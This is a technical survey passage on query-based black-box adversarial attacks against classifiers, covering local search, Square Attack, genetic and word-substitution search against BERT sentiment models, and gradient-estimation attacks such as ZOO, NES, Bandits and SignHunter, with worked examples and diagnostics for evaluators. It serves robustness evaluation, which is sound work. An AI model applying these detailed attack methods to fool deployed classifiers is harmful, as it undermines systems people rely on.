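The permitted images form a cube, and a linear function on a cube always reaches its minimum at a corner. At a corner, every number has changed by exactly +ε or −ε, except where that would take it outside the range from 0 to 1. When a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 ran until it settled, most of its changes were +ε or −ε.

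The attack still has to choose among 2^150,528 corners for a 224×224 colour image. Moon and colleagues describe each corner by the set S of positions changed by +ε, with all other positions changed by −ε. Flipping a position's sign adds it to S or removes it from S. The gain from a flip is how much it improves the attack.

#### Does greedy search have a guarantee?

Greedy methods work well on sets when the gains diminish. Formally, a function is submodular if adding a new element to a set A gains at least as much as adding it to any larger set B that contains A. If the function being maximised is submodular and never negative, local search is guaranteed to find a set whose value is at least one-third of the maximum. It inserts and removes elements until no single change helps, then returns the resulting set or its complement, whichever has the higher value.

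A counterexample in the paper shows that the attack problem does not have this property in general. The image has two pixels, both at 0, with ε = 1, and the classifier's margin is −x₁ − x₂. The attacker wants to raise the cross-entropy loss. With both pixels at −1, the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.13. Raising one pixel to +1 brings the loss to 0.69, a gain of 0.57. Raising the second brings it to 2.13, a gain of 1.43, so the gains grow instead of shrinking. In this example they grow because the loss is curved, since the margin falls by 2 each time. Real networks are not linear, however, so using the margin would not restore the guarantee for them.

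The researchers also prove a weaker bound for approximately submodular functions. It subtracts a penalty equal to the worst violation multiplied by a count of pairs of positions. This count can reach the thousands with only a couple of hundred positions, so even a small violation can make the bound useless. Their experiment is better evidence. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, local search over the corners reached slightly higher losses than a white-box attack.

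#### Blocks and lazy updates

Testing every position separately would take too many queries, so the attack starts with blocks. For ImageNet, it divides a 256×256 pattern of changes into squares of 32×32 pixels, separately for each colour. This gives 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks, all starting at −ε. After searching over these, it splits each block into four smaller ones with the same sign and searches again. Most attacks finish before the blocks become very small.

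Within each stage, the attack first measures the gain from flipping each block. It then re-measures the block with the largest gain, and flips it if the new gain is positive and at least as large as the next-largest gain measured earlier. This finds the best flip without re-measuring every block, as long as gains only shrink. If some grow, the attack can overlook a block that has become useful.

The practical version makes only one round of insertions and removals at each block size, in batches of 64 blocks. It may therefore stop while some single flip would still help, so the one-third guarantee would not apply even if the function were submodular.

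#### A worked example

A made-up classifier shows why blocks help. Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels, ε is 0.1, and the margin depends on the changes d₁ to d₄ as follows:

margin = 0.25 − d₁ + d₂ − d₃ − d₄ − 20d₃d₄.

The last term makes the classifier sensitive to whether pixels 3 and 4 move in the same direction. A search over single pixels starts with every change at −0.1 and tries each flip:

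| Query | Signs of the four changes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | − − − − | 0.25 |
| 2 | + − − − | 0.05 |
| 3 | − + − − | 0.45 |
| 4 | − − + − | 0.45 |
| 5 | − − − + | 0.45 |

The search keeps the first flip, which lowers the margin to 0.05. From there, flipping pixel 2, 3 or 4 raises the margin to 0.25, and so does undoing the first flip. The search is stuck, although flipping pixels 3 and 4 together would lower the margin to −0.35 and make the image adversarial.

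A search that starts with two blocks, pixels (1, 2) and pixels (3, 4), avoids this trap. Flipping the first block leaves the margin at 0.25. Flipping the second lowers it to −0.15, so the attack succeeds on its third query. The example also violates submodularity, because flipping pixel 3 alone from the starting corner worsens the margin by 0.20, but flipping it after pixel 4 improves the margin by 0.60.

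*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) chooses the signs differently. It tests a change to each number separately, always starting from the same image, then changes all the numbers at once. With a linear classifier, one query per number is enough, because if raising a number makes the objective worse, lowering it must help. For a neural network, the attack repeats the process from the new image. Once it succeeds, it looks for a smaller change that still works.

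Starting from the unaltered toy image, this method would raise pixels 1, 3 and 4 and lower pixel 2, reaching a margin of −0.35 at once. It resembles gradient estimation, since each test measures a difference along one coordinate and the attack uses only the sign of that difference.

### Square Attack

Square Attack also stays at the corners of the ℓ∞ cube but chooses its blocks at random. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, the red, green and blue values each change by +ε or −ε at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image, are particularly sensitive to such stripes. The stripes alone fooled one ImageNet network on at least half of the images.

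Each later query tests one square. The attack picks a random position and a random sign for each colour, then applies those signs to the change throughout the square. It keeps the square if the margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise restores what was there before. A new square can cover all or part of an old one, so the attack, unlike SimBA, can reverse earlier choices.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. For ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, they initially cover 5% of the image, which is about 50×50 pixels in a 224×224 image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. By the end, the squares are about 3×3 pixels. The attack finds a rough pattern quickly with large squares, then adjusts it with small ones. It rescales the schedule for other query budgets, so a run with a budget of 1,000 differs from the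 first 1,000 steps of a longer run.

An ℓ2 budget needs a different kind of move because it limits the total change across all pixels. The ℓ2 version picks two windows, removes the change from one, and uses the freed budget to strengthen the change in the other.

#### What the convergence result covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search of this general kind approaches a point where the gradient is zero. The proof needs an objective g whose gradient changes at a limited rate, L. It also makes three assumptions about the random change δ at each step. The average of δ must be zero, its expected squared length must be at most γ²C, and for every direction v,

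E|δ · v| ≥ C̃γ‖v‖₂,

where γ is the step size and C and C̃ are positive constants. This last condition means that no direction may be invisible to the search.

The argument follows from the acceptance rule. For a small step, the objective changes by about ∇g · δ, plus a curvature term of at most (L/2)‖δ‖². Rejecting a bad step costs a query but does not make the image worse. Random steps point downhill about as often as uphill, so keeping only the downhill ones gives progress on average, provided that the steps are small enough for the curvature term not to cancel it. With steps of size γ/√T, the result after T steps is

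smallest expected ‖∇g‖₂ ≤ (2 / (γC̃√T)) × (g(x₀) − E g(x_{T+1}) + γ²CL/2).

The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many queries.

The version of Square Attack that people use does not meet the condition on directions. Within each colour, all the pixels in a square have the same sign. If v is a checkerboard of +1s and −1s, a 2×2 square covers two of each, so δ · v is always zero and the search cannot detect any slope along v. In the paper's formula for the checkerboard, the exponent kl is a misprint for k + l.

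The condition does hold for a variant that picks a separate random sign for every pixel in the square, but this variant needs more queries in practice, probably because gradients tend to have the same sign across neighbouring pixels. Even for this variant, the theorem does not account for the perturbation budget or the limits on pixel values. It also guarantees only a point with a small gradient, where the classifier may still give the right label.

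### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm works on a population of altered inputs instead of a single one. It scores each member by querying the classifier, picks parents, favouring the best, mixes parts of two parents to make a child, and then changes the child at random. This can combine useful changes found separately, and a poor change in one member does not ruin the whole search. Andriushchenko and colleagues credit GenAttack, an early attack of this type, with weakening defences that randomise inputs or round them off. However, each generation needs many queries. *TextHacker* (2022) found that with tight query budgets on text classifiers, a population of four explored too little, while a population of thirty used too many queries per generation.

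### Models without gradients, and words

Since local search only compares scores, it doesn't need the classifier to have a gradient. A decision tree's score, for example, stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, then jumps. Measuring the slope with a tiny change would nearly always give zero. Local search can still work, but it has no guidance where the score is flat either, so its steps must be large enough to cross a threshold.

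Text has a further difficulty, because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount such as 0.01 and has to replace it with another word, usually one with a similar meaning. A sentence of W words with T possible substitutes each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For 20 words with five substitutes each, that is about 3.7 quadrillion.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of searching through these versions. Earlier papers often introduced a new search method along with new rules for which substitutions were valid, so a higher success rate could have come from looser rules. Yoo and colleagues kept the rules fixed and varied the method. Every method used the true-class probability as its objective and could change each word at most once.

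Greedy search tries every allowed substitution, keeps the best and repeats, so the number of queries grows with W²T. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best texts at each stage. Word-importance ranking needs fewer queries, growing with WT. It deletes each word in turn to measure how far the true-class probability falls, then substitutes words in order, starting with the one whose deletion caused the largest fall. Particle swarm optimisation keeps a population of texts and changes each one by copying in words from its own best earlier version and from the best text in the group.

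The results below are for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether reviews are positive or negative. The attacks took substitute words from the dictionary WordNet. Yelp reviews are long, while the film-review extracts are short. The query counts are averages per successful attack.

| Search method | Yelp success | Yelp queries | Film-review success | Film-review queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
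| Words in random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Word-importance ranking | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy search | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

For short texts, beam search is a good choice because it matches the population methods with far fewer queries. On Yelp, where the texts are long, its success rate is only about four percentage points higher than greedy search's, and it uses more than six times as many queries. The genetic algorithm is hard to recommend because, across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and substitution rules, it used more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one.

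Ranking the words barely beats a random order in this table, but when the substitutes came from HowNet, another word database, ranking raised success on Yelp from 72.3% to 91.9%. The source of the substitutes and the rules for accepting them can matter more than the search. Greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of the Yelp reviews under the strictest of the three sets of rules and on 93.2% under the loosest.

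Later work also favours greedy over genetic search for word substitutions. In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022), a genetic attack on IMDB film reviews averaged 6,493 queries and left the classifier with 45.7% accuracy, while a greedy attack averaged 1,134 queries and left it with 13.6%. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) still uses importance ranking, beam search and genetic search as baselines, with settings for low, medium and high budgets.

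### How each search gets stuck

A local search is stuck when none of the changes it can still try lowers the objective, even though an adversarial input exists within the budget. In a table of success rates, this looks the same as a robust model. An evaluator who records the objective at every query can often tell that something is wrong:

| Method | How it gets stuck | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
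| LocSearchAdv | New candidates stay close to earlier pixels, and changes that help separately can clash | The true-class probability stalls or rises and falls until the rounds run out |
| SimBA | Earlier steps have become harmful, or the useful directions have run out | Most directions fail with both signs |
| Block search | No single flip helps, but several together would | A full pass changes nothing, even after the blocks split |
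| Square Attack | The squares are too small to replace a poor overall pattern | Long runs of queries without an accepted square |
| Genetic search | The members of the population have become nearly identical | The best score stays the same for many generations |
| Greedy word search | An early substitution blocks a better one | Many words have changed, but the label has not |

LocSearchAdv's results on STL-10, a set of 96×96 photographs, fit this pattern. On one network, the attack raised the error from 29.81% to only 58.17%. Assuming the images the network already misclassified stayed misclassified, the attack failed on about 60% of the rest. Successful attacks changed about 110 pixels on average, equivalent to roughly 22 rounds, and for most of the remaining images, continuing to the limit of 150 rounds did not help.

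SimBA is a clearer case because two versions of it attacked the same kind of target. When Guo and colleagues restricted the directions to smooth, wave-like patterns, targeted attacks on ImageNet still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries. The version that used single pixels succeeded on every image. The failures therefore came from the choice of directions, not the classifier's robustness.

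A better fixed list may not solve this. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) built a list from the gradients of surrogate models. It worked better than single pixels but generally no better than the wave patterns, and the paper presents this as evidence that a single fixed list can't do much better. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) instead alternates a SimBA-style search with an attack on a surrogate model. This makes the search less likely to get stuck and raises its success rate, but requires a suitable surrogate.

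For word substitutions, *BeamAttack* (2023) argues that greedy search can stop at poor solutions and make unnecessary changes. Its version of beam search selects from both the new texts and the best texts of the previous round, so it can keep the earlier texts if all the new substitutions are worse.

When a randomised attack fails, the simplest remedy is to run it again with a different random seed. If the second run succeeds, the first was stuck. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack up to 50 times per image on robust classifiers of handwritten digits, with 20,000 queries each time, so a single image could take a million queries. On one of these classifiers, the repeated runs lowered accuracy to 92.58%, below the 93.33% left by the best earlier white-box attack.

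## Gradient estimation: probe, infer a slope, then step

A local search uses only whether a change helped. Gradient estimation also uses how much each score moved, and combines many of these measurements into one direction for changing the whole image.

### One number at a time

The most direct method measures the slope for each number in the image separately. Write d for how many numbers the image holds, L for the objective and eᵢ for a change of 1 in the i-th number alone. For a small probe size h, the slope is approximately

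gᵢ ≈ [L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)] / 2h.

This symmetric difference takes two queries per number, so a full gradient takes 2d queries, or 301,056 for a 224×224 colour image. The forward difference, [L(x + heᵢ) − L(x)] / h, which the two-pixel example used, takes only d + 1 queries, but its error shrinks in proportion to h, rather than h² as with the symmetric difference.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) never computes the full gradient. Each iteration picks 128 numbers, uses 256 queries to measure their slopes with h = 0.0001, and changes only those numbers. It updates them with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of each number's slope and squared slope, then divides the first by the square root of the second. A variant also estimated the curvature, using one extra query per iteration that all the numbers share. It was usually slower than Adam and altered the images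 more.

On small images, ZOO nearly matched a white-box attack. In untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on every image with an average ℓ2 distance of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the white-box attack. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images within 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, at about three times the white-box distance. In those iterations it measured 192,000 slopes, an average of about 62 for each of the 3,072 numbers in the coarse pattern it was adjusting. Chen and colleagues stress that 192,000 is fewer than the 268,203 numbers in the network's input, but ZOO wasn't adjusting those numbers individually. A harder targeted attack, which made the network classify a bagel as a "grand piano", first succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or 3.9 million queries.

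*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, by Bhagoji and colleagues, dates from the same period and also used coordinate differences. It reduced the number of queries by measuring groups of pixels or principal components instead of single pixels. Both attacks are now mainly of historical interest, because probing along random directions takes far fewer queries.

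### Probing every number at once

Suppose the attacker draws a random direction u, each entry an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and queries both x + hu and x − hu. A Taylor expansion gives

L(x ± hu) ≈ L(x) ± h(∇L · u) + (h²/2)uᵀHu,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Subtracting one reading from the other removes both L(x) and the curvature term. Dividing by 2h leaves ∇L · u, the slope along u.

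One slope doesn't identify the gradient, but multiplying it by u gives a vector whose average does. The i-th entry of (∇L · u)u is

gᵢuᵢ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼuⱼuᵢ.

Since uᵢ² averages 1 and uⱼuᵢ averages 0, the whole entry averages gᵢ. With n directions, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/n) Σₖ uₖ[L(x + huₖ) − L(x − huₖ)] / 2h.

Using opposite pairs is called antithetic sampling. The single-reading estimate, L(x + hu)u / h, has the same average, but the full value of L(x) adds noise to it. If the objective is 1 and h is 0.001, each entry of a single-reading estimate would be off by around 1,000.

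Ilyas and colleagues derive the same formula from natural evolution strategies (NES), a method of optimising without gradients. They replace the objective at x with its average over normally distributed images around x. On average, the formula gives the exact gradient of this smoothed objective for any h. It only approximates the gradient of the original objective, but the approximation improves as the distribution narrows.

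### An estimate by hand

Take an image with four pixels, where d₁ to d₄ are the changes to them and the objective is

L = 0.02 + 0.4d₁ − 0.2d₂ + 0.1d₃ − 0.1d₄ + 0.25(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²).

At the unaltered image, the true gradient is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1). The averaging argument also works for directions whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal chance, which makes the arithmetic easier. With h = 0.01, three pairs of queries give:

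| Direction | L(x + hu) | L(x − hu) | Slope along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 0.0221 | 0.0181 | 0.2 |
| + − − + | 0.0241 | 0.0161 | 0.4 |
| + − + − | 0.0281 | 0.0121 | 0.8 |

The first two pairs give the estimate ½ × [0.2 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 0.4 × (1, −1, −1, 1)] = (0.3, −0.1, −0.1, 0.3). Its dot product with the true gradient is 0.10. The estimate has length 0.447 and the true gradient has length 0.469, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.10 / (0.447 × 0.469) = 0.477, which is an angle of about 62°.

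Only the first two signs in this estimate are right, but they belong to the two steepest slopes. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can therefore move every pixel by the full amount against its estimated sign and still reach −0.01, where the classifier gives the wrong label. With the exact signs, the attacker would have reached −0.05.

Adding the third pair changes the estimate to (0.467, −0.333, 0.2, −0.067). All four signs are now right, and the angle to the true gradient is 12°. A fourth pair along + + − − would recover the gradient exactly, because the four directions are perpendicular to one another. Random directions usually aren't quite perpendicular, so d pairs don't give the exact gradient.

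### How large a probe?

A large h gives a biased slope because the objective curves between the two readings. A small h makes the difference between the scores so small that rounding or noise can swamp it. If each score can be wrong by up to r, and the third derivative along the probe is at most M, the error in a slope is at most

Mh²/6 + r/h,

which is smallest at h = (3r/M)^(1/3). With M = 1 and scores rounded to four decimals, the best h is about 0.05. For 32-bit scores near 1 it is about 0.004. ZOO's value of 0.0001 could put an error of up to 0.5 in each slope if the service rounded to four decimals. A service that accepts only ordinary 8-bit images causes a second problem, since the smallest possible change to a number is 1/255, or about 0.004.

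Rounding affects random directions less because, for the same h, changing all 150,528 numbers typically moves the score about 388 (√150,528) times as much as changing one number with a typical slope. A larger probe can also be useful in itself. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that finite probes measure changes over a real distance, whereas an exact gradient describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood.

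### How many directions?

For an objective that is exactly linear, the estimate from n normally distributed directions has a mean squared error of

E‖ĝ − ∇L‖² = ((d + 1)/n) ‖∇L‖².

Doubling the number of directions halves this error. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(n/(n + d)). For a 224×224 colour image this gives the following values, where the last column assumes that all the slopes have about the same size:

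| Directions | Queries | Cosine | Angle | Signs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.018 | 89° | 50.7% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.081 | 85° | 53.2% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.250 | 76° | 60.2% |
| 150,528 | 301,056 | 0.707 | 45° | 84.1% |

Probing each coordinate separately would give the exact gradient of a linear objective with the same number of queries as the last row. Attacks with random directions normally use settings near the top of the table, where the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Even so, a step along the 50-direction estimate descends about nine times as steeply as an average downhill step in a single random direction. The errors in successive estimates are also independent, so over many small steps they partly cancel while the components along the gradient add up.

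With 50 directions, the estimate is also about 55 times as long as the true gradient. Ilyas and colleagues give a bound that says the two lengths should be close, given a number of samples that doesn't depend on d. The bound is true of the list of measured slopes, suitably scaled, but not of the vector built from them. The mistake doesn't affect their attack, which uses only the signs of the estimate's components.

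#### How many signs must be right?

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how much gradient error an attack can tolerate. They computed exact gradients for 1,000 ImageNet images, kept the correct signs for a chosen share of each gradient's entries, and set the rest to +1 or −1 at random. They then used these signs to change every pixel value by 0.05 in a single step. Keeping a randomly chosen 20% of the signs fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. About half of the random signs were right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct.

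The count appears to include images that the classifier got wrong without any attack. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) repeated the experiment with an ImageNet network that classified 792 of 1,000 images correctly, and counted only those 792. If the original network was similarly accurate and its errors remained errors, a 60% misclassification rate means the attack fooled about half of the images that were initially right. In the repeat, keeping the signs of the 30% of numbers with the steepest slopes led to about 70% misclassification on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits).

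These results show that an attack doesn't need an accurate gradient, but even 60% takes about 20,000 queries to reach from scratch, according to the table above. Practical attacks instead take many steps with estimates barely better than chance.

### NES, SPSA and AutoZOOM

Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which draws directions with entries of +1 or −1, as in the worked example. The original formula divides by each entry of u instead of multiplying by it, which gives the same result for +1 and −1. If the entries were normal variables, dividing by one close to zero would produce a huge estimate.

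With +1 and −1 entries, the factor d + 1 in the mean squared error becomes d − 1. For a large image the two are practically equal, so SPSA and NES should perform alike. Uesato and colleagues compared them with ZOO on a ResNet-50 and 100 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and up to 300 steps. The classifier's accuracy was 75% before the attacks and fell to:

| Differences measured per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
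|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The paper's caption labels these figures success rates, but they are the accuracies that remained under attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZOO, which ran without the shortcuts its inventors used for ImageNet. With 256 differences per step, it could change at most 76,800 pixel values in 300 steps, about half of those in a 224×224 color image. The experiment measured how strong the attacks were rather than how few queries they needed, since the largest setting allowed nearly 2.5 million differences per image.

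Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, use directions of length 1, forward differences and an adjustable scale b:

ĝ = (b/n) Σₖ uₖ[L(x + huₖ) − L(x)] / h.

This takes n + 1 queries. The squared entries of a unit-length direction average 1/d, so b = d makes the average equal to the gradient as h shrinks. A smaller b shortens the estimate, which adds bias but reduces variance. Tu and colleagues prove that

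E‖ĝ − ∇L‖² ≤ 4(b²/d² + b²/(dn) + (b − d)²/d²)‖∇L‖² + ((2n + 1)/n)b²h²K²,

where K limits how fast the gradient can change. When n is much smaller than d, the bound is lowest at b ≈ n, which is the value they use.

The bound is too loose to show that the estimate is accurate. At b ≈ n its first part is about 4‖∇L‖², but guessing that every slope is zero gives an error of only ‖∇L‖². Even with unlimited directions, the bound never falls below 2‖∇L‖², although the actual error for b = d falls to zero as h shrinks. The bound also leaves out rounding error, so it always falls as the probe gets smaller. Changing b changes only the length of the estimate, so it makes no difference to an attack that rescales the estimate or uses only its signs, and Adam largely cancels the effect of b.

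In 50 targeted attacks on ImageNet, ZOO succeeded on 76% of images and needed an average of 2,226,405 queries to reach the first success. AutoZOOM succeeded on all of them and needed an average of 14,229, about 156 times fewer. Both methods searched over a coarse pattern of roughly 3,072 numbers, so the size of the search space can't explain the gap.

AutoZOOM's saving in queries comes from its step, not from a more accurate direction. On a linear objective with 3,072 numbers, 128 coordinates and 128 random directions both give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.2. Adam moves each updated number by roughly a fixed amount, so 256 queries in ZOO produce 128 moves in the right direction, or half a useful move per query. AutoZOOM moves all the numbers after two queries. If all the slopes have the same size, and the random direction's entries differ only in sign, the right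 moves outnumber the wrong ones by 44 on average, or 22 per query. This simple calculation accounts for a 44-fold saving. It also suggests why AutoZOOM's first successes were about three times as far from the original images, since many of its moves are wasted. Tu and colleagues therefore use one direction until the attack succeeds, then more to shrink the change. Using more than four brought little further benefit.

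### From an estimate to a step

Most of these attacks use projected gradient descent. Each step moves the image against the estimate and then returns it to the permitted region:

x ← Π(x − ηs),

where η is the step size and Π stands for the projection. With an ℓ∞ budget, s is the sign of each entry in the estimate, and Π clips each number to its permitted interval. With an ℓ2 budget, s is the estimate divided by its length. If the total change exceeds ε, Π scales it back to ε.

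Sign steps use the ℓ∞ budget efficiently because they can move every number as far as the limit allows. But they also move a number with almost no slope, whose estimated sign is close to random, as far as one with a steep slope. ZO-signSGD combines sign steps with forward differences. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly cite a result that it needs about √d times as many iterations as the same method with exact gradients, or about 388 times as many for a 224×224 image.

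Ilyas and colleagues also add momentum, which replaces the latest estimate with a running average:

m ← μm + (1 − μ)ĝ.

If the gradient stays the same and the errors are independent, momentum reduces the variance by a factor of (1 + μ)/(1 − μ). With μ = 0.9, this factor is 19, the same reduction as sampling 19 times as many directions, but without any extra queries. As the image moves and the gradient changes, however, the older estimates become misleading. Chen and colleagues saw this with Adam, whose updates kept moving the image towards the target class after the attack had succeeded, when they should have been reducing the size of the perturbation. Clearing Adam's stored averages at the first success reduced the final ℓ2 distance in one attack from 3.48 to 3.43.

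### Bandits: updating the last estimate

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry argue that NES is close to the best possible method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. They compare it with least squares, which picks the shortest vector consistent with all the measured slopes. Their conclusion is sound, because a few random directions among 300,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, and for perpendicular directions of equal length the two methods give the same direction. But their own argument relies on a theorem that limits the difference between the two methods' dot products with the gradient. For 100 queries on an image of 300,000 numbers, they calculate a limit of 1.25‖∇L‖² and call it non-vacuous. This limit rules nothing out, because the least-squares dot product can never exceed ‖∇L‖² and the NES one can never be negative.

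An attacker can do better by using prior knowledge. Along the path of an NES attack, the cosine between the true gradients at successive steps was about 0.9. NES without momentum discards the previous estimate each time. Bandits keeps a running guess v and corrects it:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two altered guesses, v + δu and v − δu.
2. Query the image after a small move along each.
3. Shift v towards whichever altered guess raised the classifier's loss more, by an amount proportional to the difference.
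4. Move the image along v and repeat.

Each step therefore uses two queries, compared with 100 samples per step for NES in the ℓ∞ experiments. Bandits is named after bandit problems, in which a player learns only the outcome of the action they choose. For small moves, the difference in the third step is proportional to the slope along u. The ℓ2 version is therefore close to NES with one direction per step, a probe centred slightly ahead of the image, and a running sum instead of momentum. The ℓ∞ version uses a different update that keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1.

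The full attack also uses tiling, which makes neighbouring pixels share a slope. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry report a version without it, so the effect of carrying the guess forward is visible separately. These figures are for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with 10,000 images and a budget of 10,000 queries each:

| Attack | ℓ∞ failures | ℓ∞ queries | ℓ2 failures | ℓ2 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
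| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits without tiling | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |

The query counts are averages over the images on which NES succeeded. Bandits without tiling averaged 1,781 queries over all its own successes in the ℓ∞ case, slightly more than NES, because it also succeeded on harder images. Carrying the guess forward halved the failures for ℓ∞ but helped much less for ℓ2.

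### SignHunter: flipping blocks of signs

If an ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient, it may not need to measure the slopes at all. SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, starts with an arbitrary list of signs and changes every number by ε accordingly. It then flips all the signs together, then the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on, keeping a flip unless it makes the objective worse. On the four-pixel objective above, with ε = 0.1, this gives:

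| Query | Flipped | Signs tried | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | + + + + | 0.05 | |
| 2 | All | − − − − | 0.01 | Keep |
| 3 | Pixels 1 and 2 | + + − − | 0.05 | Undo |
| 4 | Pixels 3 and 4 | − − + + | 0.01 | Keep |
| 5 | Pixel 1 | + − + + | 0.09 | Undo |
| 6 | Pixel 2 | − + + + | −0.03 | Misclassified |

The third pixel still has the wrong sign, but the attack can stop.

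For a linear objective, a complete pass down to single numbers recovers every sign, so SignHunter is at least as effective as the fast gradient sign method. A pass can take between two and four times d queries, whereas flipping the signs one by one would need only d + 1. But large blocks can correct many signs well before the pass is complete.

An information-theoretic bound implies that identifying all d signs could require at least d / log₂(d + 1) queries, about 8,750 for a 224×224 colour image, even if each reply gave the exact number of wrong signs. A real score indicates that number less directly, because steep slopes affect it more than shallow ones. SignHunter usually succeeds long before it has identified every sign. It fooled a standard MNIST classifier on all the attacked images with an average of 12 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

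SignHunter also came close to a white-box attack on a robust CIFAR-10 model. With up to 5,000 queries per image, it lowered the model's accuracy to 47.16%, compared with 45.71% for projected gradient descent using 200 exact gradients. It does less well with ℓ2 budgets because it changes every input value by the same amount and can't concentrate the change where the slopes are steepest. On ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget, the full Bandits attack needed fewer queries than SignHunter for success rates above about 35%.

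#### Is it gradient estimation?

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe their method, SignHunter, as sign-based gradient estimation, while *Random Logit Scaling* credits SignHunter's efficiency to "eliminating the gradient estimation". The first description refers to what the method aims to find, and the second to how it works. On a linear objective, the signs of the gradient give the best corner of the permitted cube, so searching the corners and estimating those signs are the same task.

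On a curved objective, SignHunter can settle on a corner where the objective is low but the signs don't match those of the gradient at the original image, because its probes change each number by the full ε. It accepts flips by the same rule as a local search and closely resembles the block search by Moon and colleagues, so it can get stuck in the same ways.

Bandits has a similar labelling problem. Javeri and colleagues separate gradient estimation from hill-climbing, and appear to list Bandits under hill-climbing. But Bandits uses the size of every difference to adjust its guess, rather than accepting or rejecting a trial image, so gradient estimation is the better description.

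These older estimators are still in use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts NES, ZO-signSGD, Bandits and SignHunter, along with SimBA and Square Attack. Its novelty is using their output, instead of the exact gradient, to guide an image-generating model.

### Settings and signs of trouble

Settings that work for one attack can be badly wrong for another. For Bandits, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry set the learning rate for the guess to 100 with an ℓ∞ budget and 0.1 with an ℓ2 budget. They chose these values on one ImageNet classifier and reused them on two others, including VGG16. On VGG16 with an ℓ2 budget, the full attack failed on 17.2% of images, while NES failed on 11.6%. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the published settings for NES, ZO-signSGD and Bandits performed poorly in their own software, so they retuned all three. SignHunter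 has no such settings, so it is a useful check on a gradient-estimation attack that may be badly tuned.

The record of the scores and of the changing image often shows which setting is at fault:

| Setting | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Probe size, h | Both queries in a pair often return the same score | Halving h clearly changes the measured slopes |
| Directions per step, n | The objective wanders without a clear downward trend | The queries run out after only a few steps, with the objective still falling |
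| Step size, η | The change is still well inside the perturbation budget at the end | The objective jumps up and down, and many pixels swing between their limits |
| Momentum, μ | The objective wanders, as with too few directions | The objective keeps rising for several steps after a low point |

An evaluator who owns the model can also compute the true gradient on a few images and compare it with the estimate. The cosine of the angle between them should be close to √(n/(n + d)). If it is much lower, the cause is probably a poorly chosen probe size, or scores that are rounded or noisy. Adding directions reduces the effect of random noise, but it cannot remove the bias from an overly large probe or recover differences lost to rounding.

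## Cutting the number of directions to search

Local search and gradient estimation both slow down as the number of directions grows. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 directions, and 10,000 queries can test only a small fraction of them. Many faster attacks therefore search a smaller set or take their directions from the gradient of a similar network.

### What a query buys

The following calculation, which is not from a paper, compares the two methods on a linear objective with gradient v in d dimensions and an ℓ2 budget of ε. An attacker who knew v could lower the objective by ε‖v‖ by moving a distance ε in the direction −v.

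For gradient estimation, suppose the attacker spends Q queries on opposite pairs along random directions of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. The pairs give the exact slope along Q/2 directions, which on average hold a share Q/2d of the squared length of v. One step of length ε along the estimate then lowers the objective by about

ε‖v‖ √(Q / 2d).

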